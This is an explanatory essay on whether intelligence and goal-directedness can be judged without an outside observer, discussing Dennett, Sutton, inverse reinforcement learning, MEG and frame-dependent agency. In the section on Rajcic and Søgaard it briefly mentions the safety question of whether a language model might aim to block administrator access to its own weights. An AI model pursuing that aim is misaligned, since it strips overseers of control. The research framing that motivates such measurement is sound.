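# Can Intelligence Be Judged Without an External Observer?

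## What does it mean to say that intelligence depends on an observer?

People ascribe intelligence to humans, many animals and some machines when these solve problems, learn or adapt to new conditions. The term has no agreed definition, but many definitions in artificial intelligence (AI) research share the central idea that an intelligent system is good at achieving goals.

If we judge a system's intelligence by whether it reaches a goal, someone has to say what the goal is and someone has to check whether the system reached it. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that intelligence never belongs to a system alone, because somebody outside it must do both. Others hold that whether a system is intelligent has nothing to do with who is observing it. They disagree partly because "depends" can refer to several claims of very different strength.

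In this dispute, the agent is the system whose intelligence is in question, and its environment is whatever it acts on and receives input from. An observer is anyone or anything outside the agent that describes or judges it. An evaluator is an observer that also sets a goal and checks whether the agent has reached it.

### Intelligence as the achievement of goals

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help a person or machine succeed, such as strength, height or luck. McCarthy admitted that nobody yet had a solid definition that did not refer to human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they "want to call intelligent".

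*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looks for what they have in common. Legg and Hutter found that intelligence is a property an agent has as it interacts with an environment, that it relates to success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

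The two definitions lead to different judgments of a machine that does one thing well. McCarthy considered how a program worked, and he was willing to call it "somewhat intelligent" if it performed impressively using methods that researchers already understood. Breadth matters in Legg and Hutter's definition, so a program that only plays chess would score low however well it plays.

Neither sentence involves an observer, but other entries in the collection do. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Howard Gardner tied it to problems and products that some culture values. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum tied it to finding solutions quickly when the search looks immense to observers. Hideyuki Nakashima, by contrast, described an intelligent system as one that processes information properly and acquires its criteria for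 what is proper as it does so.

### A chess program in an empty room

A computer could play chess against a copy of itself in an empty, locked office. If it deleted each game afterward, nobody would ever see the moves.

Suppose a pawn can take a chess program's knight, and no other capture is possible. The program moves the knight to safety. This is a strong move if the aim is checkmate, but a blunder in losing chess, a variant whose rules The Spectator once set out. In losing chess, each player tries to lose all their pieces, captures are compulsory, and the king is a piece like any other. If the knight had stayed where it was, the opponent would have had to take it.

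The programmers set the chess program's aim when they wrote the rule by which it scores positions, and that rule still guides its play in their absence. No person checks the result. A routine in the program recognises checkmate and ends the game, although the programmers also decided what that routine should look for. The program makes the same moves whether or not anyone is watching. The two sides disagree about whether its intelligence, such as it is, also stays the same.

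### Four claims

Someone who says that intelligence depends on an observer may mean any of the following:

- Relation: intelligence concerns an agent in an environment, never an agent by itself.
- Evidence: nobody can know that a system is intelligent without observing it.
- Standard: a verdict on a system's intelligence needs a goal that someone has chosen.
- Constitution: there is no fact about intelligence apart from observers.

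The claim that intelligence is relational is widely accepted. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) defends it under the name "agents-in-contexts", using the example of Otto, who relies on a notebook. If Otto reaches his destination more often with the notebook than without it, Otto with the notebook is more intelligent, by that measure, than Otto alone.

But a property can depend on an environment without depending on an observer. A stone weighs less on the Moon than on Earth, and would even if nobody had ever gone there. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle, 1995) counts "the moon causes the tides" among the facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, although it is a fact about two bodies. Luciano Floridi made a similar point about food in *The New York Review of Books*. Whether a substance is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, yet sand is never food. Likewise,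 the chess program cannot play if it is connected to a Go board, whether or not anyone sees it fail.

The claim about evidence is also hard to deny, and animal research shows how badly observation can mislead. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. A tester who relies on lights and shapes will therefore underrate them. A tester also can't explain to a rat what its goal is, and usually offers a reward such as food instead. If the rat fails, it may have been unable to solve the task, or it may never have worked out what the task was. McCarthy saw the same problem in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He thought that an intelligent machine could fail because it didn't know enough about people. He also noted that some people readily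 take a rather dumb program for an intelligent one.

In all these cases the observer is mistaken, so there must be something for the observer to be mistaken about. This counts against the idea that intelligence is whatever the observer at hand takes it to be. It does not refute every version of the claim that an observer's judgment is what makes something intelligent, since a defender can reply that the first observer's mistake is just a disagreement with a better observer.

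The claim about standards gives the observer a real role, which is to set what counts as success. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Searle makes a parallel point about the heart. He treats it as a causal fact that the heart pumps blood, but says that people call pumping its function, and call some hearts better than others, because they value survival. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, he writes, the noisier heart would be the better one.

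An evaluator who chooses an aim doesn't also decide how well a system achieves it. The chess program is good at reaching checkmate and bad at losing its pieces, whichever of these the evaluator asks about. But this doesn't settle whether either aim is the program's own. Dimitri Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* requires that an intelligent system's behaviour be appropriate to goals that it "plausibly possesses". "Plausibly" may mean that the system has the goals and the observer has good grounds for believing so, or that having a goal is nothing more than being a plausible candidate for having one.

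### Money and mass

The claim about constitution is the radical one, and it has defenders. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) describes intelligence as "strictly dependent on the chosen observer". In its example, a human observer can easily imagine stopping or destroying a pendulum, which reveals how little intelligence the pendulum has. The paper accepts that an observer with very limited capabilities would arrive at a very unusual concept of intelligence.

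Searle's distinction between observer-independent and observer-relative features helps clarify what defenders of this claim are committed to. A thing has an observer-independent feature, such as mass, however anyone treats or interprets it. It has an observer-relative feature only because of how observers treat or interpret it. Money is the standard example. A banknote has a certain mass because of what it consists of, but it is worth ten euros because people accept such notes at that value. As a rough test, Searle asks whether the feature could exist if there had never been any human beings or other sentient creatures. The paper could still have its mass in that case, but not its value.

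A person can hold that intelligence is observer-relative and still say that some verdicts on it are false. Money is observer-relative too, yet a shopkeeper who insists that a ten-euro note is worth fifty is wrong. Searle separates the question of whether a thing needs minds to exist from the question of whether a statement about it can be true or false regardless of anyone's preferences. In his scheme, "The moon is beautiful tonight" and "earthquakes are bad for real estate values" are both observer-relative, but only the first is a matter of taste.

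Something can depend on observers even when nobody is looking at it. A banknote in a locked drawer keeps its value overnight because that value rests on what Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls collective acceptance, and people do not stop accepting banknotes when they go to sleep. So even if everyone agrees that a chess program is just as intelligent at midnight in an empty room, this does not show that its intelligence is independent of observers, since money also keeps its value when nobody is there.

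Searle's own test makes the example harder because it also removes the people who created chess. A knight's move puts the king in check because of a rule that people accept, so without people there would be no check or checkmate, and no programmers trying to achieve them. If the same circuits had formed by accident in a universe without minds, and the same currents ran through them, a defender of observer-independence would say that they still search through possible continuations and settle on the ones that win. A critic would reply that this counts as a search, and as a successful one, only under a description that nobody in that universe has given. Searle would go further, since he holds that even computation is observer-relative.

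### Why the modest claims do not add up to the radical one

A suitcase at an airport shows that the claims about relation, evidence and standard can all be true while the claim about constitution is false. The suitcase's weight is relational because it depends on the Earth's gravity. Nobody knows it without putting the case on a scale or at least lifting it. The verdict "too heavy" needs a limit, which the airline chose. But nobody's attitude determines how heavy the suitcase is, and it is over or under the limit before anybody weighs it. So it is invalid to infer from those three claims alone that there is no fact apart from observers.

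Gershenson (2021) makes such an argument in *Intelligence as information processing*, drawing on Mario Lagunez's generalisation of the Turing test. Before anyone can decide whether a system is intelligent, the system must act and an observer must judge the action by some criteria. "In this sense," Gershenson continues, "there is no intrinsically intelligent behavior." The premise is about how people judge intelligence, but the conclusion sounds like a claim about whether behaviour can be intelligent in itself. Gershenson adds that the same action can be intelligent or not, depending on the context and the judge's expectations. The knight's retreat supports him, but only on the claim about standards.

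He also has a better argument. His own definition counts an agent as intelligent if it transforms information so as to increase its "satisfaction", a number from 0 to 1 for how far it has fulfilled its goals. He writes that observers still matter because they define the agent's goals, boundaries and scale. That is more than choosing a standard of measurement. In the locked office, an observer may count each copy of the chess program as an agent, and then one of them wins every decisive game. If the observer counts both copies as one agent, that agent both wins and loses each of those games. The comparison with the suitcase begins to fail here, because the airline's limit is no part of the suitcase, whereas a goal and a boundary may be part of what makes something an agent. If only an observer can supply them, the claim about constitution has real support.

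The main answers differ over what, if anything, an observer has to supply:

- Gershenson's answer is that observers always come in, because they define the goals and boundaries of whatever they call intelligent.
- The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals insofar as an outsider can reliably predict it by treating it as having them, a strategy he called the intentional stance.
- According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), whether a system is an agent at all is relative to a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments about such things as where the system ends and its surroundings begin.
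- Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure, and they propose a formula that takes in a vast range of environments instead of one tester's selection.
- Another view likens intelligence to colour, as some philosophers understand colour, and lets the reactions of suitable judges partly settle what has it.
- *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) looks to the computational capacity behind the achievement of goals and offers a measure of it that requires nobody to specify a goal.
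- On the account of autonomy in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an agent that must continually maintain itself can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.

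## Why might an outside judge be needed to say what a system is trying to do?

The main argument for an outside judge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is success at achieving goals.
2. To judge success, someone needs a goal to measure it against and a check on whether the system reached that goal.
3. Neither a system's behaviour nor its physics fixes a single goal.
4. So someone outside the system has to supply both the goal and the check.

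The premise that intelligence is success at goals comes from definitions like McCarthy's. Legg and Hutter give a reason for it in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: if an agent had no objective whatsoever, its intelligence "would have no observable consequences". The premise about judging is hard to deny, because a result counts as a success only by comparison with some aim. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that a system's behaviour and physics do not determine its goal. If they did, a judge could find the goal by examining the system, without adding anything of their own.

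### The intentional stance

The idea that goals depend on an interpreter owes most to Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers*, he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's actual state and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance works from what the system is for, often without looking inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what such an agent ought to do given its beliefs and goals, and predicts that the system will do it.

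The chess program in the locked office shows why people use the intentional stance. An engineer could in principle predict the knight's retreat by tracing every current through the chip, and a programmer could predict it by working through the scoring rule by hand. A visitor who knows chess but nothing about computers can predict it in seconds by assuming that the program wants to win and can see that a pawn attacks its knight.

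Explaining a system by its goals doesn't always help. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) discusses Dennett's example of a falling stone. A person who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme. It plays at a high level even without searching ahead, merely by reacting to the position on the board. The description "it wants to win at the game of go" is far shorter than a mechanical one, which would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

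Dennett contrasts two views of belief. A realist thinks that having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, "a perfectly objective internal matter of fact" about which observers can make educated guesses. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent. Dennett takes something from each view, holding that belief is perfectly objective but that people can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance.

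Dennett himself raised the worry that being a believer might be "something in the eye of the beholder". He imagined super-physicists who could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that would spell out the closing Dow Jones average. They would never need to treat a broker as wanting anything, so humans might not be believers from their point of view. Dennett's answer, which he developed in *Real Patterns*, is that the super-physicists would be missing patterns that exist whether or not they notice them. Someone who uses Dennett to argue that there is no fact about a system's goals is leaving out this part of his position.

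The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter rule for when an observer may talk of goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those movements, but they can all be explained by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Bennett's requirement that an explanation in terms of goals unite behaviour in this way is called the unity condition. A simple thermostat does poorly on this test because one mechanism, a switch that closes when the room is cold, accounts for everything it does. Bennett allows that explanations in terms of goals must also suit our interests. But whether a single mechanism explains a range of behaviour is a fact about the animal or the thermostat, and an observer can get it wrong.

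### A thermostat, its owner and its repairer

The computer scientist Richard Sutton applied the intentional stance to the definition of intelligence. His commentary *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020) starts from the phrase "achieve goals", which McCarthy had left unexplained. According to one reader's summary, Sutton holds that a system has a goal only because an observer takes a certain stance towards it.

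Sutton defines a goal-achieving system as one that is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms". His example is the thermostat. A resident understands it best as trying to keep the house at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism and doesn't need the idea that it wants anything. In his notes on a 2016 version of Sutton's piece, Andy Matuschak summarizes this by saying that having a goal is "in the relationship, not in the object".

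If McCarthy is right that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and Sutton is right that goals depend on an observer, then intelligence depends on an observer too. But the thermostat example supports this less well than it seems to, because the resident and the technician want to know different things and don't disagree about the thermostat. The technician can accept that it normally brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. The technician has to know this, because the laws of physics describe a broken thermostat just as well as a working one, and it counts as broken only in relation to the aim of keeping the room warm. The resident can also accept that the whole thing is a switch.

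The usefulness of a description varies from one observer to another. *Agents and Devices* offers a comparison that depends less on the observer, between the length of a description of the system's mechanism and the length of a description of its goal. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". The goal of AlphaGo's network is far shorter to state than its mechanism, even for a technician repairing the network.

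Some of Sutton's other remarks are hard to reconcile with his commentary. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reprinted in Moontower's *what is intelligence?*, he said that without goals "you're just a behaving system", and he denied that large language models have any. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this is not a goal. Yet plenty of people find it more useful to think of a chatbot as trying to answer their question than to think about its weights. By the commentary's definition, that should be enough to give it a goal, at least in relation to them. Sutton's reason for denying this is about the system itself. He says a language model learns what it ought to say but does not predict what the world will do in response. If that reason is a good one, some facts about a system limit which stances observers may correctly take.

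In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) described goals as maximising "an externally received number (reward)". "Externally" here means from outside the agent. The reward can come from an environment where no one is judging anything, so this description does not require an outside judge.

### One behaviour, many goals

The thermostat shows at most that observers choose between descriptions. The premise that behaviour and physics fix no single goal has support from elsewhere.

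Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses physics to argue that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what someone defines as the agent. A self-driving car can reach the car park of a football ground from many starting points and through all sorts of traffic, and players can start with a football almost anywhere in the stadium and end with it in the goal. In both cases many possible beginnings lead to one end, so the entropy of the system, which roughly measures how many states it might be in, falls. But if an observer counts the car, its fuel and the surrounding air as one isolated system, the total entropy doesn't fall, because of the second law of thermodynamics. If falling entropy is the criterion, that larger system shows no goal-directed behaviour. The criterion is broad, however, since it also covers a marble that rolls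 to the bottom of a bowl from many starting points, and few people would say that the marble has a goal.

A more precise argument, based on behaviour, comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each step a number, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, pointed out that a reward function that gives every step zero explains any behaviour. Whether a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, runs away from it or falls asleep, its total is zero, and its behaviour is optimal because nothing else would have earned more.

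Nobody would accept that explanation, but the data don't rule it out, so researchers add a requirement that does, such as that the behaviour should do clearly better than the alternatives. Simplicity is a popular requirement. *Agents and Devices* treats candidate goals as more probable at the start if they take less to describe. The observer then works out how likely it is that the system is an agent with one of these goals rather than a device following a rule.

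In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that simplicity alone will not do, once the observer admits that a system may be irrational. What a system does depends on its goal and on how well or badly it pursues that goal. Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Here are three accounts of it:

- It wants the cheese, and goes the wrong way one time in five.
- It wants to avoid the cheese, and goes the wrong way four times in five.
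- It wants nothing, and has a habit of moving towards cheese four times in five.

The mouse may be a skilled cheese-lover, a bungling cheese-hater, or a creature of habit with no goal. All three accounts predict exactly the same moves, so no amount of watching will separate them. They are also similar in length. The cheese-hater account just reverses both the goal and the skill of the cheese-lover account, and the habit account is shorter still because it leaves out the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann found that odd accounts like these are always about as simple as the simplest description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a person, with real preferences and real biases, has to contain more than a description of what the person does, so favouring simpler accounts may even count against it.

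The observer therefore has to make an assumption about how rational the system is. This is the best technical support for the main argument, but it concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour. Something inside the mouse might still show whether it wants cheese or is trying to escape and failing.

### What experiments can recover

An observer can change a system's situation as well as watch it. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a giant table that lists a move for it. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the program with the table loses to any half-competent opponent.

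Both programs had the same record, but the change of rules shows that they already differed in how they would respond to new conditions. The chess program would also do badly in losing chess, because its scoring rule would still favour moves that protect its pieces. Someone who says that the program aims at checkmate is predicting what it would do in such cases, and the prediction can be wrong.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied how much experiments of this kind can reveal. Their experimenter can repeatedly change how an agent's actions lead to outcomes and see what the agent does each time. For example, the experimenter might offer a mouse a choice between a certain olive and a gamble that yields either cheese or nothing. If the mouse switches to the gamble once the chance of cheese passes one in four, it values an olive a quarter as much as cheese. With enough freedom to vary the environment,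 the experimenter can recover the whole reward function except for its zero point and unit, which don't affect any choice.

This works only if the mouse chooses optimally and values the same things when its surroundings change. It must also care about something, because a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior. An experimenter can partly test these assumptions. If the mouse prefers olives to cheese, cheese to grapes and grapes to olives, no fixed ranking makes all its choices optimal. But a mouse that always took what it valued least would make the same choices as a mouse with the opposite values that always took what it valued most. So experiments can rule out many goals, but the experimenter still has to assume that the animal is trying to get what it wants.

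Shah distinguishes two reasons for saying that a system is pursuing a goal, one about us and one about the system. The first is that we understand the system so poorly that a goal is our best model of it. Shah suggests that this is why an AI technique often stops seeming intelligent once people understand it, and why a feat of mental arithmetic is less impressive after the performer explains the trick. The second is that assuming a goal predicts the system's behaviour in new situations accurately and precisely. The main argument for an outside judge works only if goals disappear once we understand the system. Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs suggest that some goals do not, because a person who understood both programs completely would still expect only one of them to cope with the new rules.

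### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a stated goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

To calculate it, the observer goes through four steps:

1. Draw a causal model of the situation, and mark which variable is the system's decision.
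2. State a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number saying how well it serves the goal.
3. For every level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, find the way of choosing that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as it can be.
4. Pick whichever of these ways of choosing best predicts what the system actually does, and compare it with a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

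The demand for randomness in the third step stops the observer from smuggling in assumptions beyond the goal itself. And because the observer considers every level of success, an agent doesn't have to be good at pursuing a goal in order to score. For a single decision with n options, the formula is:

MEG = the highest average of [ln(predicted probability of the choice) − ln(1/n)]

The average runs over the choices that the system really makes. The result comes in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm.

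In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each candidate prediction is that the mouse moves towards the cheese with some probability p, whichever side it is on. The best value of p is 0.8, which gives an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting left and right with equal probability would give ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's score for the goal of reaching the cheese. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

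If the goal is instead to go left, the utility function doesn't depend on where the cheese is, so each candidate prediction gives the mouse the same probability q of going left in every case. This mouse goes left 80% of the time when the cheese is on the left and 20% of the time when it is on the right, or half the time overall. The best value of q is therefore 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and the score is 0. The goal of getting cheese only when it is on the left scores about 0.10, because it helps predict half of the mouse's moves but not the other half.

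MacDermott and colleagues say that one can read MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse moves towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten, that result is about seven times as likely for a mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time as for one that chooses at random. A reward that is zero everywhere is compatible with all behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning, but it always scores 0 on MEG because it predicts choices no better than a coin toss does.

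The hypothesis that the mouse is trying to avoid the cheese and failing is harder to rule out. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number other than zero, including −1, leaves the score unchanged, so the mouse also scores 0.19 for avoiding the cheese. They explain that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a goal is an accident. An observer who wants to distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it can add a minus sign whenever the system does worse than chance. The mouse then scores 0.19 for reaching the cheese and −0.19 for avoiding it. But this convention assumes that agents do better than chance at what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that this assumption cannot be inferred from behaviour.

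If the observer doesn't know what the goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues allow a class of utility functions and use the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The result then depends on which functions the observer includes. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 if the only goals in the class are reaching the cheese and avoiding it, but scores the maximum of 0.69 if the class also includes going left.

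### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They have AI safety in mind as well as mice, because researchers want to know, for example, whether a language model has the goal of blocking administrator access to its own weights. Rajcic and Søgaard argue mainly by altering the mouse's grid.

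Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse in a grid with the cheese removed. Every route is then as good as every other, so nobody can tell a mouse looking for cheese from one just wandering about. MEG, a measure of goal-directedness, gives both mice 0, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't score above 0 for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score possible in the empty grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. They are right that MEG doesn't measure wanting. A hungry mouse and a well-fed one would both score 0 here, although only the hungry one would run to a piece of cheese if somebody put it down. But this difference between the mice exists before anyone tests for it.

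Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer formalises the situation, because it isn't clear whether the mouse "affects" an outcome it can't avoid. MEG gives a clearer answer than they suggest. If both moves lead to the same utility, the most random way of choosing is a coin toss, and the score is 0 even if the observer models the mouse's move as a cause of its fate. The example does confirm that MEG doesn't distinguish a lack of desire from a lack of opportunity. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a possible remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is to find out in controlled conditions what an agent is capable of and then compare its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow.

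Their objection about granularity is more serious. They ask whether a mouse heading for the cheese wants this piece, any piece, or only to stop being hungry, whether cream cheese would do, and whether the mouse wants to eat now or claim the cheese for later. More generally, they ask how anyone could distinguish a goal described by n propositions from a goal described by those and one more. MEG can't distinguish them if the extra proposition makes no difference in the situation at hand. In a grid where the cheese is the only yellow thing, each outcome has the same value under the goal "reach the cheese" as under "reach something yellow", so both goals score 0.19.

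An experimenter can separate those two goals with a yellow sponge, but each new experiment answers only one such question, and there is no end to the questions. Some of them probably have no answer. Perhaps nothing about a mouse settles whether it wants cheese or food that smells like cheese, just as nothing may settle whether a toddler pointing at a dog wants that dog or any dog. But this indeterminacy has limits, since nobody can reasonably say the mouse was after the sponge if it ignored the sponge every time.

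Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese and decide at the same moment, and each mouse's decision depends on the other's. The arrows in the causal model therefore form a circle, which this kind of model doesn't allow. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to break the circle, but they require further assumptions about whether the mice cooperate and what they know, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

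This shows that goals are hard to measure among agents that react to one another, but not that there is nothing to measure. Working out whether White can force a win at chess also takes more calculation than anyone can carry out, but the question still has an answer. Rajcic and Søgaard concede the general point, writing that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", although they think a lack of measurement may be a sign of a poor model.

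An observer who can't find a system's goal in its behaviour might instead train a second program, called a probe, to recognise goals from the system's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard also have doubts about this approach, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, and a goal may not lie wholly inside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to search for something yellow may be heading for cheese without any notion of cheese, and a therapist may tell a client that she is really searching for recognition.

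To test their doubts, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting data points into two groups. They then used probes to try to identify, from a network's raw weights, which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly. The result is weak support for that conclusion, because the networks only sorted points and didn't act in any environment, so it is questionable whether they had goals to find. Rajcic and Søgaard also grant that the probes may have failed to detect goals that were there, though they think this unlikely because linear and non-linear probes failed alike. The therapist example also fits badly with their conclusion. If she can be right about what her client is searching for when the client is wrong, then there is a fact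 about what the client is searching for, even if it isn't encoded in the client's head.

### From stating a goal to creating one

Rajcic and Søgaard say that measuring goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework someone used to model it. A defender of MEG can agree, but reply that this relation is a fact. The mouse's movements score 0.19 nats for reaching the cheese, and anyone who uses the same variables and utility function will get that figure. An evaluator who chooses a different goal will get a different, equally correct figure.

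The reply keeps the measurement from being a matter of opinion, but it doesn't identify the mouse's goal. The mouse has one score for reaching the cheese, another for going left, another for taking cheese only on the left, and so on without end. All of these scores are facts about the mouse, but none of them shows which goal is its own. This is a problem only if intelligence means success at the system's own goals. If any stated goal will do, an evaluator can name one and measure how well the system reaches it, and the verdict will be true for everyone.

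The main argument for an outside judge has a gap. Its premises support the claim that someone must specify a goal before anyone can judge success. Its conclusion is that someone outside the system must "supply" the goal, which can mean either stating it or creating it. A doctor who tests for a virus has to specify which virus to test for, and without a test nobody may ever know that the patient has it, but specifying the virus doesn't infect the patient. Similarly, stating a system's goal need not create it.

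Informal discussion of Dennett also moves from limits on knowledge to limits on what exists. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) asserts that "there's no observer-independent fact of the matter" about whether a system is an agent. One commenter extended this to whether anything is anything. Another, dxu, objected that limits on what people can know don't by themselves imply limits on what exists. Even if I can never be certain that the sky is blue, it may still have a colour.

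This objection doesn't prove that systems have goals of their own. A goal may still be more like style than like a virus, in which case there may be nothing for the observer to discover. But that would need a separate argument, showing that nothing in a system's inner workings, in the history that shaped it or in what it must do to keep itself going makes one goal rather than another its own. The results on inverse reinforcement learning can't show this, because they concern only what an observer can work out from a system's choices.

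## Does dependence on a chosen description amount to dependence on an observer?

People have to fix more than a goal before they can assess a system. To judge whether a thermostat is an agent, for example, they must also decide whether the heater is part of it, which of its properties to track, and what counts as adapting. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame, and argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to one. By agency they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which is close to McCarthy's definition of intelligence and to Legg and Hutter's.

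If they are right, agency might exist only from somebody's point of view, and perhaps intelligence too. That depends on what a frame is and on whether one frame is as good as another.

### Four conditions of agency

Abel and his colleagues start from a 2009 definition of an agent by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, and divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Abel and his colleagues argue that nobody can establish that a system meets any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

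Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who described a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what acts and observes, or just another object nearby. The boundary is just as movable in software. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game and shrinks the screen image before processing it. An engineer can count the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game.

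Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may seem different from the other conditions, because drawing it means choosing which system to ask about. If one person assesses the stick's owner and another assesses the owner together with the stick, they may not disagree about anything. The case for frame-dependence therefore rests on all four conditions.

The source of an action seems obvious in simple cases. A bird originates the flapping of its wings, but a wall does not originate its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it over. For a more exact account, Abel and colleagues turn to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. In its main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If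 an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns of this, it starts going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

Anyone who applies this test has to choose which variables to include, and the choice can change the result. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will not adapt, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally isn't. Leaving out a variable can also change the apparent goal. In a model of the mouse that omits the cheese,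 the test would identify the mouse's position as its goal.

For the third condition, Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of doing so. A rock's behaviour likewise fits the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Anything a system does is consistent with some reward function, so observers need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that principle is part of the frame.

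They follow Lotfi Zadeh on adaptivity. He wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. The chess program in the locked office makes different moves in different positions, and someone who counts any change in output as adaptation will say it adapts all the time. If it always makes the same move in the same position, someone else can say it follows one fixed rule and never adapts.

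Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a rigorous definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, so applying their conclusion to intelligence requires a further premise. Their supporting claims are weaker than the conclusion. They say that "nearly all" agents admit several plausible boundaries, that in some cases the choice of variables decides whether an agent is present, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. Some systems may therefore get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. A person may be one, since Kenton and colleagues report that their method reliably classifies humans as agents.

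### Two complaints about frames

A decade earlier, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, criticised Legg and Hutter's definition for assuming that an environment, an agent distinct from it, and a clear goal for that agent already exist. A universal goal that covered every other goal would not help, because whatever served one part of it would harm another. Weinbaum and Veitas think that general intelligence begins earlier, when problems and the agents that have them take shape.

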